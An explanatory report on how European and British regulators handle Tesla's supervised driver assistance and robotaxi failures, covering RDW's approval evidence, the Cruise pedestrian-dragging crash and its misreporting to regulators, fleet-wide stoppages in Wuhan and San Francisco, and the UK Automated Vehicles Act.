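RDW compared these test vehicles with recent Teslas that did not have the system. This was sensible because the cars in both groups have similar bodies, brakes and automatic emergency braking. A comparison with all cars on the road would have mixed the effect of the software with the benefits of a new car. However, Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland, and if they also did so elsewhere, the test vehicles may have had trained drivers while the other Teslas had ordinary owners.

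The distance is also short for counting crashes. Human drivers in the independent study of Waymo had 4.06 crashes per million miles, a rate that would produce four or five crashes in 1.8 million km. With so few crashes, RDW could detect only a very large difference, unless it also compared more frequent events such as hard braking. RDW doesn't say in its explanation which events it counted or how the two groups compared.

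Carmakers normally report on such systems once a year, but RDW has for now required monthly reports from Tesla. By mid-2026 it had counted nearly 40,000 equipped cars and about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If that means no incidents of a defined kind, the 95% upper bound on their rate is one per 8 million km. This is weak evidence about deaths, because at the latest American rate, ordinary driving would cause about 0.15 deaths over that distance, so none would be expected anyway.

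At the human crash rate in the Waymo study, drivers would have about 60 less serious crashes in 24 million km, so the system's record would be impressive if "relevant" covered all such crashes. That rate comes from American cities and is only a rough guide to Dutch roads, but the gap between 60 and RDW's count is wide enough to suggest that RDW means something narrower. It might count only crashes that the system caused, or only serious ones. RDW does not define the term or make clear whether the system was switched on for the whole distance.

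These figures all measure the software and the driver together, because a driver was present throughout. If the car drifts towards a cyclist and the driver pulls it back, the record shows no crash. Measuring the two together is right for a supervised system, provided that owners supervise as well as the test drivers did. To judge how the software would perform without a driver, one would also need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

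### The dispute over the undisclosed file

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked RDW nine questions and attached them to its letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). ETSC requested the evidence behind RDW's statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. It cited 2024 US research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond what technologies such as automatic emergency braking already achieve.

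RDW replied in general terms that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, so it cannot always disclose the substance. The June explanation answered ETSC's question about monitoring after approval, but not its questions about driving at night, drivers holding a phone, or how much hands-off driving slows reactions.

In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it called it only "at least as safe". Both times it credited strict driver monitoring. The June claim is probably enough for Article 39, which requires equivalence, but it does not support the statement that ETSC questioned.

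Other governments can examine the evidence in the file before they recognise the approval, but independent researchers cannot. Traficom said in June that it was reviewing the approval documents with RDW and Tesla. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold software designs, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of crashes in each comparison group or the definition of a relevant incident. Waymo still competes even though outside researchers can check its crash reports.

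Trusting the file also requires trusting the authority that examined it. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes correspondence that Reuters obtained through public-records requests. In April 2025 Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of RDW's work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should suffice, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely. An RDW employee wrote of a proposed meeting about software updates that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details".

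Companies often argue about fees, and European rules make carmakers pay for these reviews. Remote monitoring can also be adequate for a routine test. RDW did not simply follow Tesla's timetable either. In November 2025, it said that both sides were working towards a decision in February 2026, but that it would approve the system only once its safety had been convincingly shown. It gave its approval that April. The remark about updates is harder to excuse, since an update can change how the whole fleet drives.

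According to ETSC, Reuters also reported on 15 June that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. In its explanation, which does not mention that report, RDW states that the Tesla data it used complied with European rules and that it independently validated how Tesla had collected them. Readers outside the authorities cannot test either claim.

### From 50% over the limit to 10%

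The approved system originally let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit it had detected. Traficom explained that the car would adapt its speed to the situation rather than hold the set speed constantly, as cruise control does. On Finnish motorways it could not exceed the 120 km/h maximum, but on a street with a 50 km/h limit the setting allowed 75 km/h. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 75 km/h it has 2.25 times as much energy as at 50 km/h and takes about 2.25 times the braking distance to stop.

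According to Traficom, RDW and Tesla gave two reasons for letting the car exceed the speed limit. The first was that the system sometimes misreads the limit, and the driver then needs a way to avoid going dangerously slowly. The second, from Tesla, was that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster. This does happen in real traffic, but an authority that accepted the argument would be approving a machine that breaks the law because people do. Traficom also noted that speeding is very common in Finland and could become just as common with the system.

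According to GlobalAutoRegs's record of a UN working group discussion, ETSC had argued that assistance systems should enforce the speed limit they detect and that drivers could override it with the accelerator. If the system misread a sign, the driver could then speed up for as long as necessary without leaving a higher setting in place for the next street. On 29 September, ETSC (2026) went further and argued that the speed margin breached UN and EU rules. It called on governments to reject both the margin and the function that adapts speed to traffic.

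Governments also objected. Just Auto reported that the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless the speeding function was removed. Estonia shared the concern but approved the system because the driver remains ultimately responsible, according to an earlier report in Claims Journal (2026). Germany offered to vote in favour if Tesla changed the name and cut the margin to 10%.

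Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla itself then asked for the cut to the speed margin, and that RDW approved it on 3 November. The car may now drive at 55 km/h where the limit is 50. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the margin also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that the other speed functions are off by default.

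The first justification largely no longer applies after the change. If the system reads a limit of 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 80, a 50% margin lets the car reach 75 km/h, but a 10% margin lets it reach only 55. The driver has to press the accelerator to go faster, much as ETSC proposed. The 10% margin leaves a small tolerance for keeping up with traffic, and the car can still exceed the limit if its owner chooses.

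RDW judged that the original approval still covered the modified system and notified the nine other states that had already recognised the approval. That is reasonable for a stricter speed setting. But Tesla can change the software remotely, and those states rely on RDW to decide when a change is large enough to need another examination.

### Whether the driver can step in

Traficom says the system's "primary means of risk management" is active monitoring and intervention by the driver. The driver does the job that a second brake controller or a backup computer might do in a driverless taxi. According to RDW, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver stops paying attention, the system gives warnings and eventually disables itself temporarily.

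These sensors can detect where a person is looking, but not whether that person is ready to act. ETSC stressed this point in a June letter to transport ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). It argued that people become less attentive as such a system appears to drive better, and that a test track cannot reveal what happens over months of ordinary use. The Dutch record from mid-2026 could not settle this, because its 24 million km were spread across nearly 40,000 cars, an average of only about 600 km each.

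Finland questioned whether drivers could take over in time. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first reach for it, perhaps while it is turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during an extra half-second of delay. Traficom observed that the system sometimes reacts faster than a human can, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes instead of responding to them. It was especially concerned about slippery roads and about overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* also warns owners that they may need to intervene around pedestrians and cyclists, and on narrow roads with oncoming traffic.

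Traficom nevertheless viewed the system favourably overall. It said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver and could reduce accidents caused by human error. Both judgements can be true, because a system may prevent many ordinary crashes and still cause a few that its driver has no time to avoid. Whether it improves safety depends on the balance between the two, which nobody has published for European roads.

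ETSC also pointed to the United States, where NHTSA is investigating whether the system runs red lights and whether it fails to warn drivers when its cameras' view is impaired. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes. RDW had already said that the American and European versions use different software and are not comparable.

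That is a fair answer to the concern about red lights, at least until someone shows that the European version makes the same mistake. By the same reasoning, American mileage cannot count in the system's favour. The argument is a poor answer to the concern about overreliance, because drivers' tendency to trust the system too much does not depend much on the software version.

Tesla has since tightened the monitoring. According to Jakobi, attention warnings now come sooner, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The wheel requirement will have little effect on city streets and country roads, where hands-off driving is new.

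### Twelve countries and a postponed vote

Lithuania and Estonia recognised the Dutch approval in May, and Belgium and Denmark had followed by 12 June. Slovenia became the sixth country in September, accepting RDW's approval rather than testing the system itself (The Next Web, *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*). The Czech Republic joined later that month, and Latvia became the tenth in October. Finland agreed in November, after the speed margin had fallen (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). Italy then brought the total to 12.

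The twelve recognitions vary in how much independent support they give RDW. Finland spent months examining the file and questioning Tesla, so its agreement is a second opinion. Recognition by a country that relied on the Dutch examination adds no new evidence.

The committee had not voted by 5 December 2026. Its meeting was postponed from 1 to 7 and then to 15 December, according to *Tesla FSD* (San Vicente, 2026), and ETSC says only that a vote is possible that day. The Commission is preparing a draft decision, but Jakobi reports that the Commission has written that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary.

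Most of the early adopters are small, so the population requirement gives the large states most of the influence. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's people, and if neither backed the system, nearly every other country would have to. France first opposed the system and later decided to run its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister said France would vote in favour, and his ministry asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads. If France and Germany had been bound to accept the Dutch approval from the start, they would have had much less power to obtain the lower speed margin.

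A vote in favour would also affect other carmakers, because Article 40 would then require the Commission to start adapting the general rules. ETSC expects this to mean proposing amendments to Regulation No. 171. Traficom estimates that adapting the rules would take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology without an exception. ETSC wants a public discussion before the vote, because the committee meets behind closed doors and outside groups have no formal way to question the evidence. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the committee set aside 25 minutes for the subject at its meeting on 6 October.

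## Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong way or all at once

Unlike a driver assistance system, a robotaxi can't leave a bad situation to a person at the wheel, so its software has to handle it, usually by stopping. In 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then started moving again with her underneath. In later incidents many robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked the streets.

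### The Cruise crash, second by second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco. A woman was walking across the road ahead against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

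Cruise hired Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, including the car's own video and sensor recordings, and reconstructed this sequence:

| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
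| 1.17 s before | She separates from the Nissan. |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. |
| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 s after | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s after | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 5.8 s after | Monitoring software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders an immediate stop. |
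| 8.8 s after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

Before the first impact, the Cruise software tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other or where the pedestrian might then end up.

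Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. At night, people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, and stopping from that speed takes at least another 1.1 seconds. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. The car's computer could react faster than a person, but to avoid her completely it would have had to start braking at the moment she landed. Exponent did not calculate how much braking slightly later would have reduced the force of the impact.

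Exponent says that after the impact, however, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over, depending on what the car had hit, how severe the impact was and where on the car it occurred. In this case, the software would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal collision. It registered a side collision, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane.

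The software located an impact from the positions of the objects it was tracking just before contact. By then the pedestrian was lying on the road, and the car's lidar (laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. So the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

The car should still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its digital map, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

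Exponent found no broken part or software fault that could have contributed. The crash is an example of functional insufficiency because the software encountered a situation its engineers had not provided for. Even the final stop was triggered by a check meant for something else. The monitoring software detected the left rear wheel turning out of step with the others and treated this as a malfunction.

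Cruise had a five-level scale for such malfunctions, which measured how much driving ability the car had left. At level 2 the car could drive back to its depot, at level 3 it pulled over, and at level 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. The scale had no level for the car's condition after it hit the pedestrian, when it had all of its driving ability but no correct information about what was underneath it.

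Pulling over reduces risk only if the car can move without hurting anyone, so the software needs accurate information about its surroundings before it starts. Cruise's software relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, so the safeguard failed together with the function it was backing up. A better rule would be for the car to stay put after hitting a person until independent evidence, such as a reading from a sensor under the car or a worker's check of the camera images, shows that the space is clear. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, this would only block a lane, but the rule would be much harder to defend on a motorway.

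Cruise did adopt something closer to that rule. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems, all with the defect, and says that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new software. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5% and 39%, so a long test programme could easily have missed the problem. At the same rates, one would expect between 3 and 27 such collisions over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

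### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that in meetings with NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the mayor's office, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Nobody mentioned it aloud, because the plan was to let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly.

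Cruise's leaders were preoccupied that night with press reports that blamed their car for the first impact. Shortly after midnight, the press staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, not yet knowing that this was wrong. Cruise kept giving journalists an incomplete account even after it had the full video.

Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse, because NHTSA requires them to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. The first report is due within a day of learning of such a crash, and an update is due on the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, neither report mentioned the dragging, and Cruise first described it in an update on 3 November. NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October, a month before it had an accurate report.

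Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents, but they did not interview the regulators and could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the law firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

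Later that year, Cruise accepted a less favourable account. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two accounts differ partly because Quinn Emanuel was mainly describing the spoken briefings, while the criminal charge concerned a written report. Still, someone who had read only the law firm's conclusions would have thought the matter less serious than Cruise later admitted.

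Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, a modest sum for a company backed by General Motors. Cruise paid $500,000 under a three-year agreement that postponed prosecution, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It had offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000, but the commission asked why it should not pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days on which it had withheld information. Cruise agreed to pay the larger sum, according to Claims Journal (2024).

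Losing permission to operate did Cruise more damage. The DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere. Cruise had already ceased business when NHTSA closed its defect investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injury, and records that the car had taken avoiding action each time. This suggests Cruise's greater weakness was what its cars did after a collision, though five cases are too few to be sure.

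### The same mistake in every car

All 950 Cruise systems had the same defect, but only a rare kind of crash exposed it. Waymo's trouble with school buses, by contrast, arose in a common situation.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations using cameras on its buses. Five of them happened after Waymo told the district that software updates would solve the problem. In December, Waymo filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, which had received the corrected software by 17 November. The district reported more violations after that date, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

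If one human driver misjudges a stopped bus, the next driver may still judge it correctly, but cars running the same software tend to repeat the mistake. A company can correct the whole fleet within days, but an incomplete correction leaves part of the problem in every car.

Engineers can test a correction by replaying the recorded incidents and checking that the new software stops. Cruise's statement that its car would have remained stationary on 2 October is this kind of result. Such a result shows that an update handles one known case, but not that it would handle a bus half hidden by a lorry or one whose lights come on as the car draws level. Austin's cameras were valuable because they gave an independent count after the update, from buses that Waymo had not chosen.

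### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis across the Chinese city of Wuhan stopped in the road at the same time. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters cited a traffic police officer who said that at least 100 cars were affected, while 凤凰网 gave a range of 80 to 100. Police said that nobody was hurt. However, some of the cars had stopped on ring roads, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting them from behind.

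Something the cars shared must have failed, because so many would not have broken down separately at the same time. If each of 1,000 cars broke down independently about once in 1,000 hours, the fleet would average one breakdown an hour, and the chance of 100 in the same hour would be effectively zero.

The cause is less certain. The police's preliminary finding was "system failure". 凤凰网 says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot, and Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) also treats dependence on central cloud systems as the weakness. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. These accounts agree, but a faulty software update or map could also stop many cars in one evening. As of September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial technology site.

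How passengers fared depended largely on where the car had stopped. The one who heard about the network fault waited ten minutes, pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, opened the door and walked away. Another was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police arrived. Neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car had brought useful help. The doors worked, but getting out into moving traffic on an elevated road may be more dangerous than staying in the car, so stopping is a much poorer safe state there than on a side street.

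China responded by suspending new robotaxi licences (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*). It began issuing them again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan's outer districts in August. The draft of China's new national standard, completed in June, addressed the suspected cause by requiring cars to respond reasonably with their own onboard systems when their connection is unstable or remote help fails.

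This requirement makes sense whatever happened in Wuhan. A car that has lost its connection but can still detect its surroundings and steer could leave the ring road and park. It should stop where it is only when it can no longer leave and park safely.

### Dark traffic lights and a queue for help

A failure outside the cars had a similar effect in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left about 130,000 customers without power, and traffic lights across the city stopped working. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some for a long time, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

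An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's article described the halt as a built-in safety response to the dead lights. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But sometimes a car sends staff a request to confirm its choice. These requests are normally few, but during the power cut they came in a burst, staff fell behind and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

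This kind of help is called remote assistance. A UK paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes it from three other kinds of remote support. Remote assistance provides information while the automated system keeps driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere drives the car. In remote fleet management, staff observe the cars but take no part in the driving. Remote termination disables automated driving features until someone lifts the order.

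If a remote driver's video arrives half a second late, the car brakes half a second late. A late answer from a remote assistant usually only holds the car up, because the car keeps monitoring the road and can brake by itself. A wrong answer can still cause harm, for instance if the assistant confirms that a junction is clear when it isn't. Enough late answers can also block a city's streets, as happened in San Francisco.

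A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each needing two minutes of help once an hour, would require 2,000 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep about 33 people busy. If every car needed help every ten minutes, the work would rise sixfold and occupy 200 people.

Suppose the company has 40 people on duty, comfortably more than 33, when a power cut raises demand to the higher level. They can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars stand still while they wait, the fleet eventually settles with 160 cars driving, 40 getting help and 800 waiting about 40 minutes each, even though no car is broken.

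Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than keeping 200 people on duty for a rare power cut. Waymo said after the power cut that it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help with the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood might produce a burst of different requests. The UK paper raises the possibility of new requirements for how a system performs when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Such requirements would cover all of these events.

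### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

The location of these workers became a political issue on 4 February 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the US Senate's commerce committee that some of them worked in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey, whose questions had prompted the disclosure, objected that people abroad were influencing cars on American roads, that their information might be out of date by the time they acted on it, and that the arrangement created a cyber security risk. He also objected to the loss of American jobs.

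Peña replied that the assistants only give guidance and that the car stays in charge of the driving. This largely answers the worry about delay, but not the one about security. Someone who broke into the system could send false advice to many cars at once wherever the staff were based, though more sites and longer connections give an attacker more places to try. Distance also matters less than whether the assistant has been trained to understand the scene, such as an American school bus or a police officer's hand signals.

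Waymo later told Markey in writing that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, for about 3,000 cars. If each request took two minutes, as in the illustration, 70 people could answer 2,100 an hour, or 0.7 per car. If every car needed help every ten minutes, the company would need 600 assistants. Real requests may be much shorter than two minutes, so the assistants could probably answer more of them. Still, with so few assistants, Waymo's cars must handle nearly all their driving without help, and the company depends on their not needing it all at once.

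### Fewer crashes, and failures that crash rates miss

Kusano and colleagues nevertheless found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Their peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

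The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the company's reports to NHTSA and counted them regardless of who was at fault. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways, and adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive most. They also corrected for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, because leaving those out would make human drivers look safer than they are.

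The authors work for Waymo, but the independent study described in the first section also found far fewer crashes. The 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes is the least certain result. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes. The Waymo study also combines results from successive software versions.

For the failures in this section, the more important limit is that the rate counts only crashes. It does not rise when a car passes a school bus without touching anyone, or blocks a fire engine at a dark junction. The Cruise collision would count once, as a crash with a serious injury, whether or not the car had then moved off. A rate per mile is also the same for 100 stoppages spread over a year as for 100 on one evening, though only the second can close a ring road.

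NHTSA required some of the missing information in its settlement with Cruise. Every 90 days, the company had to report important software updates, known traffic violations (including those that brought no fine) and the safety metrics it would use to decide whether to expand or reduce its operations. Cruise closed within a few months, so the order had little time to work. To judge the risk of another stoppage like the one in Wuhan, a regulator would also need to know the largest number of cars that had stopped at once, how long they blocked the road and how long they waited for help.

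## The UK's answer to who is responsible when nobody drives

Prosecutors charged Cruise over a false report, not over how its car had driven. Ordinary traffic law is hard to apply to driverless cars because it holds the driver responsible. It punishes the person who runs a red light, and compulsory insurance covers harm for which the driver is liable. If nobody was driving, there is no one to fine or ban. An injured pedestrian may then have to prove that a company designed its software badly, which is much harder than proving that a driver was looking at a phone.

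Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before driverless cars become common. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives many of the driver's responsibilities to named companies, and the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes insurers pay injured people before disputing who was at fault. Most of the 2024 Act depends on regulations the government has not yet made.

### Blaming nobody, or the nearest person

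In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The maker or user of an ordinary machine usually can, but a machine that learns may behave in ways neither could foresee. Matthias concluded that because society is unlikely to give up such machines, it faces harm for which nobody is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

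People can be responsible for a risk without controlling each movement of a vehicle. Staff at a robotaxi company decide when to release the software, where to use it and how much testing is enough. They know it will sometimes make mistakes, even though none of them decides that a car should run a particular red light. The law also makes people pay for harm they did not foresee, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving.

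This reply works well for compensation and for penalties on companies. It is weaker on moral blame, because a company's car might kill someone even if the company made every decision carefully. Another philosopher, John Danaher, calls the result a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that blame tends to fall on the human nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation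 that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

Some operators do deserve blame. An operator whose job is to watch the road, but who watches a television programme instead, has failed to do something they could have done. Excusing every operator would also weaken the incentive to pay attention. Whether blame is fair depends on how much chance the operator really had to prevent the harm.

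### The companies that replace the driver

Under the 2024 Act, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, with nobody monitoring it or the road in order to intervene. Tesla's driver assistance fails the test because the driver has to watch for its mistakes. Authorisation is separate from technical approval, which will largely follow the UN rules.

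When judging safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a published statement of principles. By law, these principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), from the Department for Transport, contains a draft statement of ten principles. For instance, vehicles should respond to hazards proactively, interact safely with the emergency services and drive themselves only within the limits of their design.

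The draft sets a standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier consultation found this unambitious. The department argues that careful and competent drivers are already better than average, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and delay the benefits.

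The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because small British trials would not produce enough data to test it. The principles instead describe behaviour that an examiner can observe before approving a vehicle. The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible for ordinary traffic, but the Cruise car made its worst mistake after a collision of a kind that few driving tests would include. The government must publish a yearly assessment of how authorised vehicles perform, which could reveal such failures, but only after they happen.

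Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, named on a public register. The entity is the company (or, in principle, the individual) with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It could be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) justifies the financial condition partly by the cost of updating software throughout the vehicle's life and of paying any penalties.

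This is a practical answer to Matthias. The entity is responsible because it has accepted the role, whether or not it could have predicted a particular mistake.

If the vehicle doesn't need anyone on board who can drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The operator detects and responds to problems such as a breakdown or a passenger who falls ill. One company may hold both roles. An operator may pay another firm to provide remote assistance, but the operator keeps ultimate legal responsibility, according to the Department for Transport. It will be a crime to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to drive unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

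The two roles can overlap. When Waymo's cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut, the software requested confirmation too often and the staff responded too slowly. In Britain, the entity would be responsible for the software problem and the operator for the slow responses. If a vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can penalise the entity even if the operator was partly at fault, unless the operator's failure to meet its licensing duties was the whole cause.

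### What the person in the seat still answers for

Some authorised cars will still need someone who can take over. While the car drives itself, this person is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence because of how the car drives. This immunity can continue after the person takes control. For example, if the car hands over when it is already too close to a red light to stop, the user is not guilty of running the light, provided they then drive as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver.

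For other purposes, the user is still legally the driver. They must hold a licence, stay sober and awake, and remain in the driving seat. They may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen, but may not use a hand-held phone. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or an illegally parked car that the user has chosen to leave. It also does not apply if the user has tampered with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions.

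The most important limit applies when the car issues a transition demand, a request that the user take over within a set time. When that time runs out, the user becomes responsible for the driving, even if they have not touched the wheel. The Act does not fix the length of this period. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 310 metres.

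A very short warning would allow a company to pass the blame to the user just before a crash. The government must therefore require that the car gives the user enough time to take over and copes safely if they do not respond. If the user fails to take over and the car then fails to cope safely, the user stays immune for what results.

A user who takes over in time may still drive badly because they have not yet understood the traffic around them. When the car's earlier behaviour contributed to the offence, a court must ask what a careful driver could have done "in the circumstances", which should allow it to consider how suddenly the car handed over. But the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, so their defence may depend on data held by the company.

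### Telling the regulator the truth

Companies know much more about their vehicles than regulators do. The 2024 Act therefore makes it a crime for an entity or operator to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information that it must provide. The offence covers information that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, though a company that took all reasonable precautions has a defence.

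The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Leaving the dragging out of a report, as Cruise did, would probably have been the basic offence. It could have become the more serious offence only if another car had later injured someone in a similar way.

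Since a company cannot go to prison, the Act extends the basic offence to individuals. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The government can also require a company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, that person is guilty too unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. A junior employee in this position could take the blame for executives who kept them uninformed. The Department for Transport expects companies to nominate someone senior, which would reduce this risk if the regulations required it.

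Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without determining blame, much as Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators do. They can demand information and interview a witness before the police do. Their reports may include findings that let a reader infer who was to blame, but cannot give an opinion on it.

Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake to an inspector who is not building a case against them. But the Act leaves it to later regulations whether courts may use the inspectors' reports and the information they collect. If companies' lawyers expect interviews to be used in court, the inspectors will learn less.

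### A red light and an injured cyclist

Suppose the scheme is fully in force, and a roadside camera photographs an authorised car running a red light in Leeds while its user reads the news on the built-in screen. Normally the police would find out who was driving, and that person would face a fine and penalty points. But the car's records show that it was driving itself, so the user has committed no offence.

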